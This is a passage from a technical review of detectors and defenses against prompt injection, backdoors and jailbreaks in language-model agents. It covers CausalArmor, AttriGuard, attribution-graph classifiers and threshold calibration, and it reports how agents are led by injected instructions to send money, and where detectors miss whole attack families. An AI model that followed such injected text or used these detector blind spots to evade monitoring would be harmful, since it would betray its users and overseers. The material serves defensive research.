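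| Toxic text | a request to say something toxic | a similar request without "toxic" | 0.98–1.00 |
| Backdoors | harmful requests with a trigger such as "BadMagic" | the same requests without the trigger | 0.93–1.00 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because the wording of the prompt is enough to predict the answer in every task. Searching for "BadMagic" would correctly classify every prompt in one of the backdoor datasets. Zhang and colleagues did not compare LLMScan with a text classifier trained on the same prompts, so it is unclear whether the causal effects improve on predictions made from the text alone. The jailbreak test also seems to contain no harmless requests, so it can't measure how often LLMScan would flag ordinary users.

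Most of the useful signal came from layer effects. For toxic text on Llama-2-7B, a detector using only layer effects scored 0.95, while one using only token effects scored 0.61. Token effects are also slow to compute. For 30-token prompts, the whole scan added 3.8 seconds to the 3.1 seconds needed to answer. Token effects take about 0.04 seconds per token, so a 2,000-token document would take at least 80 seconds. Because agents read long documents, defenses for them intervene on whole tool results rather than individual tokens.

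### CausalArmor

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, compare the influence of the user's request with that of each tool result. Their hypothesis is that the request has the most influence on a legitimate action, while a successful injection overtakes it. The procedure is:

1. The agent proposes an action. If the action is not privileged (sending, writing or executing something, for example), or if the context contains no untrusted text, the system executes it without a test.
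2. Otherwise, a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, computes the probability of the action with the full context, without the user's request, and without each tool result in turn. With n tool results, this makes n + 2 contexts, which the model processes as one batch.
3. The system converts the probabilities into influences and divides them by the number of tokens in the action.
4. It flags every tool result S for which Δ(S) > Δ(U) − τ, where U is the user's request and τ is a margin, 0 by default.
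5. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, rewrites the flagged results, removing instructions and keeping facts relevant to the request.
6. The system replaces the agent's reasoning after the first flagged result with a placeholder. The agent then chooses its action again.

In the payment example, 2.89 exceeds 0.06, so the system would flag the email. Dividing by length doesn't affect the result when τ is 0, because it divides both influences by the same number. A larger τ flags more results. The system uses the smaller model because many commercial models don't give users the probabilities that the test needs.

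Step 6 deals with an agent that has already accepted the injected instruction. In one example, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and follow its instructions. The notice announces a rent increase and contains an injected claim that the file will open fully only after a money transfer. The sanitizer removed the injection, but the agent's earlier reasoning still included the transfer as a required step, and the agent sent the money. When the reasoning was hidden, the agent updated the rent payment instead. Hiding the reasoning lowered the average attack success rate across models and attacks from 1.75% to 0.29%.

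Kim and colleagues also derive a bound on the probability that an attack succeeds at some point in T steps:

P(success) ≤ T · M · exp(−(β + γ))

Here M is the number of malicious actions available, β is the agent's preference for the right action once the untrusted text is removed, and γ is the additional advantage that the sanitized text gives the right action. With T = 10, M = 5 and β + γ = 8, the bound is 0.017. With β + γ = 3, it is 2.5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The proof requires γ to be positive, which amounts to assuming that the sanitizer works, so the bound doesn't guarantee safety against an injection that the sanitizer leaves in place.

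### AttriGuard

Deleting a tool result removes its facts along with any injected instruction. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, try to remove only the instruction's force. They test every tool call the agent proposes, privileged or not:

1. A language model rewrites the latest tool results. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences and commands into reports, so that "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." A stricter setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for acting.
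2. The agent receives the original request, its own past actions and the rewritten results, and proposes its next step again. The system never executes anything from this shadow run.
3. If the shadow run doesn't call the same function, the system blocks the original call. If it makes an identical call, the system executes the original. If only the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the call fits the user's task.
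4. After a block, the agent receives an empty result with a warning and carries on with the user's task.

In the payment example, the shadow run would read that the email asks for a payment. If it then only summarized the email, the system would block the payment. The shadow run reuses the agent's past actions because it could otherwise follow a different but equally reasonable plan and cause a false alarm.

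The original run keeps the unaltered text, which helps the model complete harmless tasks. When He and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini act directly on the rewritten text, no attacks succeeded, but the model completed only 62% of harmless tasks, compared with 71% under the normal procedure. Rewriting structured data alone still let 12% of attacks succeed.

*MELON* (2025), an earlier design, instead replaces the user's task with a neutral prompt that normally requires no tools, keeps the tool results, and checks whether the agent still makes the same calls. *AgentSentry* (2026) combines the two approaches in four replays, with the user's input either intact or masked and the tool result either raw or sanitized.

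### Attack success, useful work and cost

Both teams used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. The table shows results for an attack that poses as an important message from the user. Each cell gives the figure without the defense, then with it. The last column gives the defended agent's running time under attack as a multiple of the undefended agent's. He et al. measured running time under a different attack, which also names the tools to use.

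| Defense | Agent model | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 32.5% → 0.6% | 53.6% → 56.3% | 2.0× |
| CausalArmor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.3% → 0.0% | 89.4% → 82.5% | 1.5× |
| CausalArmor | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1% → 0.1% | 92.8% → 86.6% | 1.4× |
| AttriGuard | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 33.0% → 0.0% | 57.6% → 67.4% | 2.8× |
| AttriGuard | Llama-3.3-70B | 22.1% → 0.0% | 59.8% → 54.4% | 2.9× |

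Both defenses stop nearly all of these attacks. Their effect on useful work is less certain, because each percentage in that column comes from fewer than 100 tasks. Still, the losses of six or seven points on the two strongest models deserve some attention, because those models did the most useful work without the defenses.

CausalArmor needs one batch of the smaller model for each privileged action, plus a rewriting call for each flagged result and a new action from the agent. This made the agent 22–30% slower on harmless tasks. AttriGuard needs a shadow run at every step that includes a tool call, plus the rewriting and sometimes a judge. On Llama, its input tokens per task roughly doubled, from 22,770 to 45,419. It still had much less overhead than CaMeL, a system that plans without seeing outside data. CaMeL also stopped every attack, but it completed only 38% of harmless tasks on Gemini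 and took about 14 times as long as the undefended agent.

Kim and colleagues ran a harder test on DoomArena, where the attacker reads a shop assistant's conversation with a customer and rewrites the product catalog to match. CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 73.6% to 71.0%.

He et al. left out 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attacks and 4 of its 96 user tasks because either the attack needed no tool call or the user had explicitly let outside text decide what to do. The main objection to both defenses concerns the second kind of case.

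### Influence and authority

A user may ask an agent to send money to Alice and let it look up her account number with a banking tool. The transfer then depends heavily on the tool's output, even though the user chose the recipient. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) distinguish *influence* (what shaped an action) from *authority* (whether the user permitted it). They argue that a detector that measures influence will mistake legitimate tool use for an attack.

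They built 24 cases involving bank transfers, emails, calendar invitations and Slack accounts. Each case has two versions, with the same action and the same user permission. The user states a required value, such as the account number, in one version, and a legitimate tool supplies the same value in the other. For each version, they computed CausalArmor's margin, Δ(U) − Δ(S), which is lower when an action looks more like an attack.

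Moving the value to the tool lowered the margin in all 24 cases, by an average of 1.18 with Llama-3.3-70B as the scoring model and 1.01 with Gemma-3-12B. Changing the action to one the user had not permitted, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice, lowered it by a further 0.53 and 0.46, respectively. Moving the value was harmless, but it lowered the margin roughly twice as much as changing the action did.

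The formula almost inevitably produces a score that mostly reflects how hard a value is to guess. If an account number has ten random digits and appears only in the tool result, the model has about one chance in 10¹⁰ of producing it without that result, so the tool's influence is about ln 10¹⁰ = 23. Even if removing the user's request cuts the probability of the transfer from 0.90 to 0.001, the request's influence is only 6.8. Ahad and colleagues found this pattern, with the relocated value accounting for 99.7% of the shift on Llama and 96.4% on Gemma.

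Their false-alarm figures come from 48 authorized and 48 unauthorized actions per scoring model, all derived from the same 24 cases.

| Scoring model | Threshold | Authorized actions flagged | Unauthorized actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | τ = 0 | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | set to avoid false alarms | 0% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | τ = 0 | 72.9% | 91.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | set to avoid false alarms | 0% | 37.5% |

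These cases were designed to be difficult, so the rates don't predict how many false alarms an operator would see. But the problem also occurs in ordinary benchmark tasks. The user's request had the most influence in 75% of decisions where the user had supplied the needed value, and in only 17% where the agent had to find it. In a separate check, a reconstruction of CausalArmor raised an alarm on 18 of 26 harmless decisions. The original code was unavailable, and the reconstruction let through more attacks than Kim and colleagues reported (3.4% on its main test), so the original may behave somewhat differently.

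### Do the two designs already answer the objection?

CausalArmor reduces the harm from a false alarm, but not the number of false alarms. It rewrites the tool result instead of blocking the action, and the sanitizer has instructions to keep relevant facts, so Alice's account number should survive. In the reconstruction, rewriting took about 2.4 seconds per alarm. Kim and colleagues' results on harmless tasks suggest that most false alarms do little damage. But an alarm is still poor evidence of an attack, and an operator who switched from rewriting to blocking would probably stop a lot of legitimate work.

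AttriGuard handles the account-number problem better because its rewriting keeps the number available to the shadow run. Ahad and colleagues report that it allowed every harmless run they tested. But when the tool text contained an instruction that conflicted with the user's, it blocked 47.1% of authorized actions and 36.3% of unauthorized ones, with 240 trials of each. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that it blocked unauthorized actions more often.

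The main failure came before the judge in step 3, because the shadow run exactly reproduced 57.5% of the unauthorized actions and the system executed them without sending them to the judge. The judge blocked 85% of the unauthorized actions that reached it and 66% of the authorized ones. The rewritten text probably still influenced the shadow run enough to produce the unauthorized actions, although Ahad and colleagues did not establish this.

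AttriGuard looked better when the agent could finish its work. On 14 tasks with a conflicting instruction, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without the defense and 2.9% with it. After 12 of 13 blocked unauthorized actions, the agent went on to do what the user had permitted. But each of the nine times AttriGuard blocked an authorized action, the user did not get the intended result. On the same tasks without the conflicting instruction, the agent completed 46 of 70 runs without the defense and 39 of 70 with it.

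The tested version also had a flaw. When every result in a batch came back empty after a block, the system sometimes skipped its check on the next batch of calls. As a result, 18 of 168 privileged calls ran unchecked, and two of them had the unauthorized effect.

Neither design determines what the user has authorized. This is hard in the case of the landlord's notice because the user told the agent to follow the file's instructions, so both the rent change and the fraudulent transfer depend on the same file. CausalArmor relies on its sanitizer to distinguish them, and AttriGuard excludes such complete delegation from its scope.

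*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) relies more on a separate check to make the decision. At each step, the agent predicts which tools it is likely to need next. If it proposes an unexpected tool, ActGuard masks passages one at a time to measure how much each shifts the agent toward that tool over the most plausible expected one. This score uses only the tool's name, so a hard-to-guess account number can't inflate it. For the same reason, the score would miss a payment to the wrong person, so ActGuard separately checks where the arguments came from. A language model then reads the suspicious passages alongside the user's request, and ActGuard masks only those that the model confirms as malicious.

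Some attacks contain no instruction for such a model to find. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes a software publisher whose package description falsely claims that a competitor's package is no longer being developed. An agent asked to choose a package believes the claim and installs the publisher's package instead. The user wanted the agent to decide from the descriptions, so their strong influence is legitimate. AttriGuard's rewriting is also designed to preserve factual claims. Louck and colleagues instead use the ownership records that registries already keep to check whether a publisher is entitled to make claims about a package. When this check was used to decide which descriptions to edit, it stopped 130 of 131 successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices.

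## Classifying the graph of a model's internal computation

Removing a passage shows how much an answer depends on it, but not how the model used it. An *attribution graph* records some of the intermediate steps. Its nodes are tokens and internal features, and its edges give the strength of each contribution from one node to another. Researchers can measure the size and shape of such a graph and train a classifier on the measurements. So far they have used these classifiers mainly to find wrong reasoning and wrong answers, and there is very little evidence on whether they work for jailbreaks.

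### From prompt to graph

Besides its attention heads, each transformer layer has a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's activations separately. The output of the feed-forward part is hard to read because thousands of numbers change at once. A *transcoder* is a second network that learns to reproduce this output with only a few active units, called features. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, write it as

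f = σ(W₁x + b₁),  m̂ = W₂f + b₂

where x is the input, f is the list of features, σ sets most of them to zero, and m̂ approximates the true output m. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognize, such as multiplication.

The graph for one prompt then takes four steps:

1. Run the model with transcoders in place of the feed-forward parts. Add an *error node* at each layer for the remainder, m − m̂, so that the totals still match the original model.
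2. Hold the attention weights and normalization factors at their values from this run. The contributions between features are then linear and add up.
3. For each edge, multiply the activation of the source by the effect of one unit of it on the target. If a feature has an activation of 4 and each unit adds 0.5 to the input of another feature, the edge has a weight of 2.
4. Work backward from the output and drop the nodes and edges with little influence on it.

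*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes circuit-tracer, an open-source tool that computes these graphs, and Neuronpedia, a website that displays them for selected models.

Two of these steps limit what the graph can show. The error nodes make the replacement match the original model even if the transcoders are poor, but then much of the influence runs through these nodes, which explain nothing. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what passed through a head but not why the head attended where it did. That is a serious gap for prompt injection, where the shift in attention is the best-studied signal. The attention graphs in the section on hallucinations leave out the feed-forward parts but need no transcoders.

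### Two features of a five-node graph

Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". After pruning, the graph has five nodes: the tokens "capital" and "France", a feature for French things, a later feature for the French capital, and the output "Paris". It has five edges:

- "France" → French things
- French things → French capital
- "capital" → French capital
- French capital → "Paris"
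- French things → "Paris"

The *edge density* is the number of edges divided by the number of ordered pairs of nodes, |E| / (|V|(|V| − 1)). Here it is 5/(5 × 4) = 0.25. The longest path runs from "France" through both features to "Paris" and has three edges. Without the edge from the feature for French things to the feature for the French capital, the density would be 0.20 and the longest path would have two edges. A classifier would receive (0.25, 3) for the first graph and (0.20, 2) for the second.

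A graph's density depends heavily on its size. If nodes have three incoming edges on average, the density is 3/(|V| − 1), which is 0.1 for a graph of 31 nodes and 0.01 for one of 301. A longer text usually produces a bigger graph, so a difference in density may reflect only a difference in length.

### Finding wrong steps in a chain of reasoning

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, had Llama-3.1-8B solve problems step by step and tried to predict which steps were wrong. Their method, CRV, computes a graph at the last token of each step and keeps the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. The classifier receives three groups of features:

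- **Global statistics:** the number of active features, the probability of the most likely next token, and the entropy of the next-token probabilities.
- **Node statistics:** the mean, maximum and spread of the activations, the influence of the nodes (including error nodes), and the number of active features in each layer.
- **Shape:** edge density, the number of disconnected pieces, how central the most central nodes are, and the shortest path from any input token to the output.

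The classifier uses gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. The tasks were Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Zhao and colleagues kept a label for the expressions only when a program and a larger language model agreed on it, but relied on the language model alone for the word problems. They discarded every step after the first wrong one, because it is unclear whether a correct calculation from a wrong number counts as correct.

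The table gives AUROCs. "Output scores" is the best of five measures of the model's confidence, and "layer trajectory" is the best of three measures of how activations change from layer to layer.

| Task | Share of steps that are wrong | Output scores | Layer trajectory | Activation probe | CRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.588 | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.759 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.765 | 0.694 | 0.544 | 0.925 |
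| Word problems | 6.6% | 0.626 | 0.565 | 0.560 | 0.702 |

CRV did best on all three tasks, by a wide margin on the expressions. Despite the 126,624 steps, the Boolean figure has a standard error of roughly 0.04, because only about 250 steps were wrong and about 50 of those were in the test set.

The comparison is probably unfair to the activation probes. The best output score on arithmetic comes from the model's raw scores for the next token, which the model computes from the last layer's activations, so those activations contain information that a probe with an AUROC of 0.544 did not capture. The probes read the average activation over a step, and on two of the three tasks the best layer was the embedding layer, before the model has computed anything.

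Even at 0.925, CRV would raise a lot of false alarms. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, it had to flag 37% of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps with 120 errors, it would catch 114 of the errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms. On the other two tasks, it had to flag about 80% of the correct steps to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

The shape of the graph also mattered less than the method's premise suggests. On arithmetic, removing the shape features lowered the AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the node statistics lowered it to 0.883. Most of the information the classifier needs seems to be available from which features are active and how strongly, without tracing any paths, but Zhao and colleagues did not test a classifier on the feature activations alone.

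The graph works best when it is computed after the model has written the step. Computing it just before the step lowered the AUROC to 0.860 on arithmetic and 0.687 on Boolean expressions, and left it unchanged on word problems. An operator who wants a warning in advance could therefore still get one, with some loss of accuracy.

#### Transfer between tasks

A classifier trained on one task did poorly on the others. The columns here are the test tasks.

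| Trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| Word problems | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

Only one of the six transfers to a new task, from arithmetic to Boolean expressions, beat the best output score, which needs no training. Training on all three tasks gave good results on arithmetic and word problems but lowered performance on Boolean expressions by 11 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors leave different patterns in different kinds of reasoning. Someone building a detector would therefore need to collect labeled errors from every kind of task it will be used on.

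#### Do the flagged features cause the errors?

Zhao and colleagues tested this on two examples. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers used the graph to find one very active feature in the last layer associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the right answer, 147. In the other example, −(5 + 4 × 9), the model subtracted 41 from −1 and got −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 instead.

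These edits show that individual features can change what the model writes next, but they are much weaker evidence that the patterns CRV measures cause errors. Suppressing a multiplication feature should make multiplication less likely whether or not CRV flagged the step, and two hand-picked successes are not enough to estimate a success rate. Zhao and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and consider CRV too computationally intensive for routine use.

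*CodeCircuit* applies the same approach to computer code, with one graph for each line that Gemma-2-2B writes. It adds a ratio comparing the total influence of the error nodes with that of the features, on the theory that a computation the transcoders can't explain is more likely to be wrong. He, Zhao and colleagues report that the method outperforms confidence scores and layer trajectories in Python, Java and C++.

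### Jailbreaks in paired graphs

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, compared graphs in pairs. Each of their 30 pairs has a harmless prompt, such as a question about cooking techniques, and an attack, such as one that moves from cooking to chemistry to explosives. They ran both on Llama-2-7B-Chat, matched the features that behaved alike, and measured four changes:

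- **Graph deviation:** the share of nodes without a match.
- **Suppression:** the number of features that lost more than half their activation under attack.
- **Emergence:** the number of active features that appear only under attack.
- **Path rerouting:** the relative change in the strength of the 20 strongest paths in the harmless graph.

The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights. A path with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 in the harmless graph has a strength of 0.20. If its strength under attack is 0.05, the rerouting is (0.20 − 0.05)/0.20 = 0.75.

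Four of the 30 attacks succeeded. Path rerouting had a correlation of 0.46 with success (p = 0.010), and the other three measures did not correlate significantly with it. Among the 11 attacks that lead from a harmless topic to a harmful one, all four successes had a rerouting score of at least 0.88, and all seven failures scored 0.67 or less. If rerouting were unrelated to success, this split would happen about once in 330 tries. But Wagle and colleagues chose this subset and its threshold of 0.8 after seeing the results.

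The labels are also doubtful. The model generated only ten tokens per prompt, and two of the responses that count as successes open with "As a responsible and ethical AI language" and "As an engineering consultant, I must point". Both could begin a refusal or a warning, although Wagle and colleagues report that the first goes on to give technical content when the model writes more.

The main result did not hold up when the graphs covered layers 0–15 instead of only layers 0–5. The correlation fell to 0.21 (p = 0.26), and the new rerouting values for the same 30 pairs were unrelated to the old ones. The paper attributes this to poor transcoders in layers 3 and 5–10. But the two worst, which explain only 21% and 44% of the variation, are in layers 3 and 5, which the main analysis already included. In another test, removing the error nodes left the replacement model with predictions that no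 longer resembled the original model's. The features in these graphs may therefore describe little of what the model computed.

Another experiment used 500 new pairs in which the harmless prompt and the attack had unrelated topics. The two graphs in each pair had almost no nodes in common, and path rerouting was exactly 0 for every pair, including the 42 with successful attacks.

This work describes differences but does not train a classifier or build any other detector. It never compares two harmless prompts, so its false-positive rate is unknown. A larger obstacle is that every measure requires a harmless counterpart to the attack. An operator receives only the attack and would have to guess what the user might have asked instead. Setting the three most strongly emerging features to zero also did not restore refusal in any of the four successful attacks.

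### Wrong answers from retrieved passages

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for wrong answers rather than attacks. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds passages relevant to a question and puts them in the prompt. Guo and colleagues used three sets of questions that require combining several passages. From each set, they took 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers by Llama-3-8B, as judged by another language model. They grouped features by token position, so each edge runs from one token to another.

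Graphs of correct answers had longer paths and a higher edge density. Graphs of incorrect answers had more groups of three nodes with no edges between them, and their influence was more concentrated on a single node. Incorrect answers also relied more on the early layers. Guo and colleagues interpret this as the model matching words in the passages without combining the facts.

The detector is a *graph transformer*, a network that takes the whole graph as input, together with summary numbers such as density and longest path. It was trained on half of the graphs from each dataset and tested on the other half. It was on average 11.5 percentage points more accurate than asking the model whether its own answer was correct. With 500 test answers per dataset, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But asking the model is a weak baseline, and the detector was not compared with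 an activation probe or with Lookback Lens, which suit the same task and need far less computation.

They then changed the model's attention on 667 questions whose passages included distractions. They strengthened the influence of the question and halved the early attention to the passages, which raised accuracy from 56.5% to 61.6%. This suggests that some errors come from relying on the passages too soon. The experiment doesn't test the graph features directly, because it changes attention weights that the graph treats as fixed.

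### Do failures fall into distinct types?

If each kind of failure left its own pattern in the graph, an operator could tell from an alarm what had gone wrong. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in 57 cases where Qwen3-0.6B failed at following instructions, writing code or doing mathematics. For each failure, they identified the first wrong token and a better alternative, then traced why the model preferred the wrong one. In 34 cases, a heat map over the input was enough to show a likely reason, such as too little weight on the word "commas" in an instruction to avoid them. They analyzed graphs for the other 23.

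Grouping these 23 cases by how the preference built up over the layers gave clusters of 13, 7 and 3. These clusters matched a grouping by the preference's source (earlier words, the marker that starts the text, or the model's own bias at that position) no better than chance, with an agreement score of −0.004, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tan and colleagues conclude that no single grouping captures how the failures differ.

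This is evidence against sorting failures automatically, but only weak evidence against detecting them. Tan and colleagues compared failures with one another, never with correct answers, and with only 23 cases they could have missed all but the most obvious clusters. Their graphs also use whole hidden activations as nodes instead of transcoder features. A trained classifier can work even where no clusters are visible. When Zhao and colleagues plotted their steps in two dimensions, the wrong ones fell within the region occupied by the correct ones, yet CRV still ranked them fairly well.

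### Length as a rival explanation

CRV's transcoders keep up to 128 active features per token in each of 32 layers, or up to 4,096 per token in total. The total number of active features therefore largely measures the length of the text, and it is one of five measures that Zhao and colleagues single out as highly predictive. The model also made more errors on longer problems, getting 95% of the arithmetic problems with three operators right but only 53% of those with ten.

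They partly addressed this by scoring problems with five, seven and ten operators separately, and CRV still performed best at each level. This removes most of the difference in prompt length, but steps still differ in how far into the solution they come. Later steps have more text before them, and a wrong step is always the last in its chain because they discarded everything after the first error. Testing a classifier that uses only token count and step position would show how much this matters.

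The retrieval results are harder to explain by length alone. If correct answers just had longer reasoning, their graphs should have longer paths but lower density, and Guo and colleagues found longer paths and higher density. But they did not match the answers by length.

*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis et al., 2026) reports a result that is more doubtful. Logistic regression on five graph features predicted hallucinations about images in Gemma-3-4B with an AUROC of 0.68 on 150 answers. The most influential feature was the average distance between linked tokens, which was 69.6 for correct answers and 64.5 for hallucinated ones. That difference could easily reflect the length of the answers.

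*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) averages each feature over a whole conversation turn and divides the edge weights by the lengths of the turns, which should stop the weights from depending on length. The resulting graphs are much smaller, but they can't show which words in a turn mattered.

### New transcoders for each model

An operator needs transcoders for the exact model being monitored, and therefore access to its activations. Zhao and colleagues trained theirs on 10 billion tokens of text with 32 H200 GPUs. Damianos and colleagues needed about seven hours of training per layer on a single older A100. *CodeCircuit* avoided this training by using transcoders that others had published for Gemma 2.

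A fine-tuned model may not need new transcoders. Zhao and colleagues trained theirs on general web text, although the model was tuned for chat, and further training on chat conversations made no consistent difference.

The classifier is less likely to carry over to another model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measured the graphs of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Average density was 0.150 in the smallest model and 0.036 in the largest, and the choice of model explained 93% of the variation in density. A density threshold set on one of these models would be meaningless on another.

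Each new prompt also needs its own computation, which is slow for long prompts. Tan and colleagues avoided transcoders partly because their prompts, which averaged 12,374 tokens on a benchmark of agent tasks, were too long. Even with their faster method, the backward computation on Qwen3-8B took 0.04 seconds for 63 tokens and 13 seconds for 1,508, so a text 24 times as long took over 300 times as long to process.

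## Setting the alarm threshold and counting what is caught

Most of the results so far are AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold, but an operator has to choose one.

### From a false-alarm limit to a threshold

The builder first decides what share α of harmless prompts the detector may flag. The detector then scores a calibration set C of harmless prompts, and the threshold τ is the score that only a share α of them exceed:

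τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x ∈ C})

Here s(x) is the score of prompt x, and Q₁₋α is the value that a fraction 1 − α of the scores fall at or below. With 200 calibration prompts, ten score above the threshold at α = 5%, but only two do at α = 1%, so the 1% threshold depends on two or three scores. At α = 1%, the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 3%, even if new traffic is exactly like the calibration set.

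In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internals on four chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B). The jailbreaks came from twelve attack families, and the attackers did not adapt them to evade the detectors. The detectors were GradSafe, which compares parameter gradients; HiddenDetect, which compares hidden activations with a direction associated with refusal; a linear activation probe; and, as a baseline, perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the model.

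The fourth detector, MTK, was their main case. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues designed it to work without examples of jailbreaks (*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, 2026). Its reference set has 800 harmless and 800 plainly malicious prompts.

1. Run every reference prompt through the model and store the hidden activations of its last token at each layer.
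2. Do the same for the new prompt. At each layer, sort the 1,600 reference prompts by their distance from it, and average the positions of the ten nearest harmless ones.
3. Give the resulting list, with one number per layer, to an *isolation forest* trained only on harmless prompts. This algorithm divides the data with random cuts and treats a point as unusual if a few cuts are enough to separate it from the rest.
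4. Flag the prompt if it is more unusual than the threshold allows.

Step 2 is easier to follow with three neighbours instead of ten. If the nearest reference prompts are, in order, harmless, malicious, harmless, malicious, malicious and harmless, the harmless ones are in positions 1, 3 and 6, which average 3.33. If the three nearest are all harmless, the average is 2, the lowest possible value. Zhang and colleagues expected a jailbreak to be close to malicious prompts in some layers and to harmless ones in others, so its average would fluctuate between layers. MTK uses activations rather than attributions, but like GradSafe it needs both a reference set and a calibration set.

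### Curated prompts give thresholds that are too low

Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a dataset of curated instructions. They then measured the false-positive rate on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which were typed by real users.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
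| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With so few calibration prompts, chance alone could produce a rate of up to about 9%, but 16 of these 20 rates are higher. On WildChat, a second set of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5%.

Part of the explanation is that MTK's reference set and the probe's training data also included Dolly prompts, so both detectors gave other Dolly prompts unusually low scores, which lowered the threshold. But GradSafe and perplexity don't use Dolly prompts and also went well over the limit, so curated instructions must also differ in other ways from what users type. Equally small calibration samples from ToxicChat gave MTK a lower false-positive rate, so the size of the calibration set was not the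 main problem.

Thresholds do sometimes carry over to new data. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest in prompt injection by email, the organisers calibrated their defences mostly on short, synthetic emails, for a false-positive rate below 5%. On 1,000 real Enron emails, the false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 5.7%. It may have helped that both sets were emails, which vary less than what people type to a chatbot.

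Calibrating on real prompts solves the false-alarm problem but greatly reduces detection. With thresholds from ToxicChat, MTK's false-positive rate on new ToxicChat prompts was 3.2–5.4%. On Llama-2, its average detection rate over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. For GCG jailbreaks alone, it fell from 92.9% (close to the 95% Zhang and colleagues reported) to 42.9%. Both thresholds were set for a nominal 5% false-positive rate.

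### How a high AUROC can hide a blind spot

Results also differ widely between attack families, which the averages don't show. SAA jailbreaks put a request into a fixed template and add an optimised suffix. On Llama-3, MTK ranked them above harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.918, but at the 5% setting it caught only 0.2% of them.

These figures are compatible because an AUROC of 0.918 means that an SAA prompt scores higher than 91.8% of harmless prompts on average, while the detector flags a prompt only if it scores higher than about 95% of them. If every SAA prompt scored higher than exactly 92% of harmless prompts, the AUROC would be 0.92 and the detector would catch none of the attacks. If both groups' scores instead followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.918 would correspond to catching about 63% of the attacks. SAA prompts probably score so close together because they share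 a template.

A detector can go from missing most of such a family to catching all of it with a small increase in the false-positive rate. On Llama-2, MTK detected 11.4% of SAA prompts at a measured false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. On Llama-3, however, the linear probe's AUROC on SAA was only 0.586, so no reasonable threshold would have helped.

The original SAA prompts all contained the same harmful request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 new ones with different requests. Adding the suffix cut the share that MTK caught from 93.5% to 11.2% on Llama-2 and from 96.9% to 0.7% on Llama-3. The researchers did not optimise the suffixes again for the new requests, so some of these prompts may not work as jailbreaks.

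Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, 11 had at least one family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20%. Nine of the 11 still had such a family when SAA was excluded, and in eight of those nine, the families included harmful requests translated into Zulu.

The next table gives the average detection rate over the twelve families, with thresholds set on real prompts for false-positive rates of 1% and 5%.

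| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% / 57.0% | 17.4% / 74.2% | 16.0% / 60.8% | 36.9% / 55.4% |
| Linear probe | 36.3% / 70.5% | 41.6% / 68.3% | 28.6% / 50.6% | 18.8% / 40.3% |
| GradSafe | 22.0% / 69.7% | 20.0% / 64.6% | 17.8% / 35.0% | 21.3% / 41.0% |
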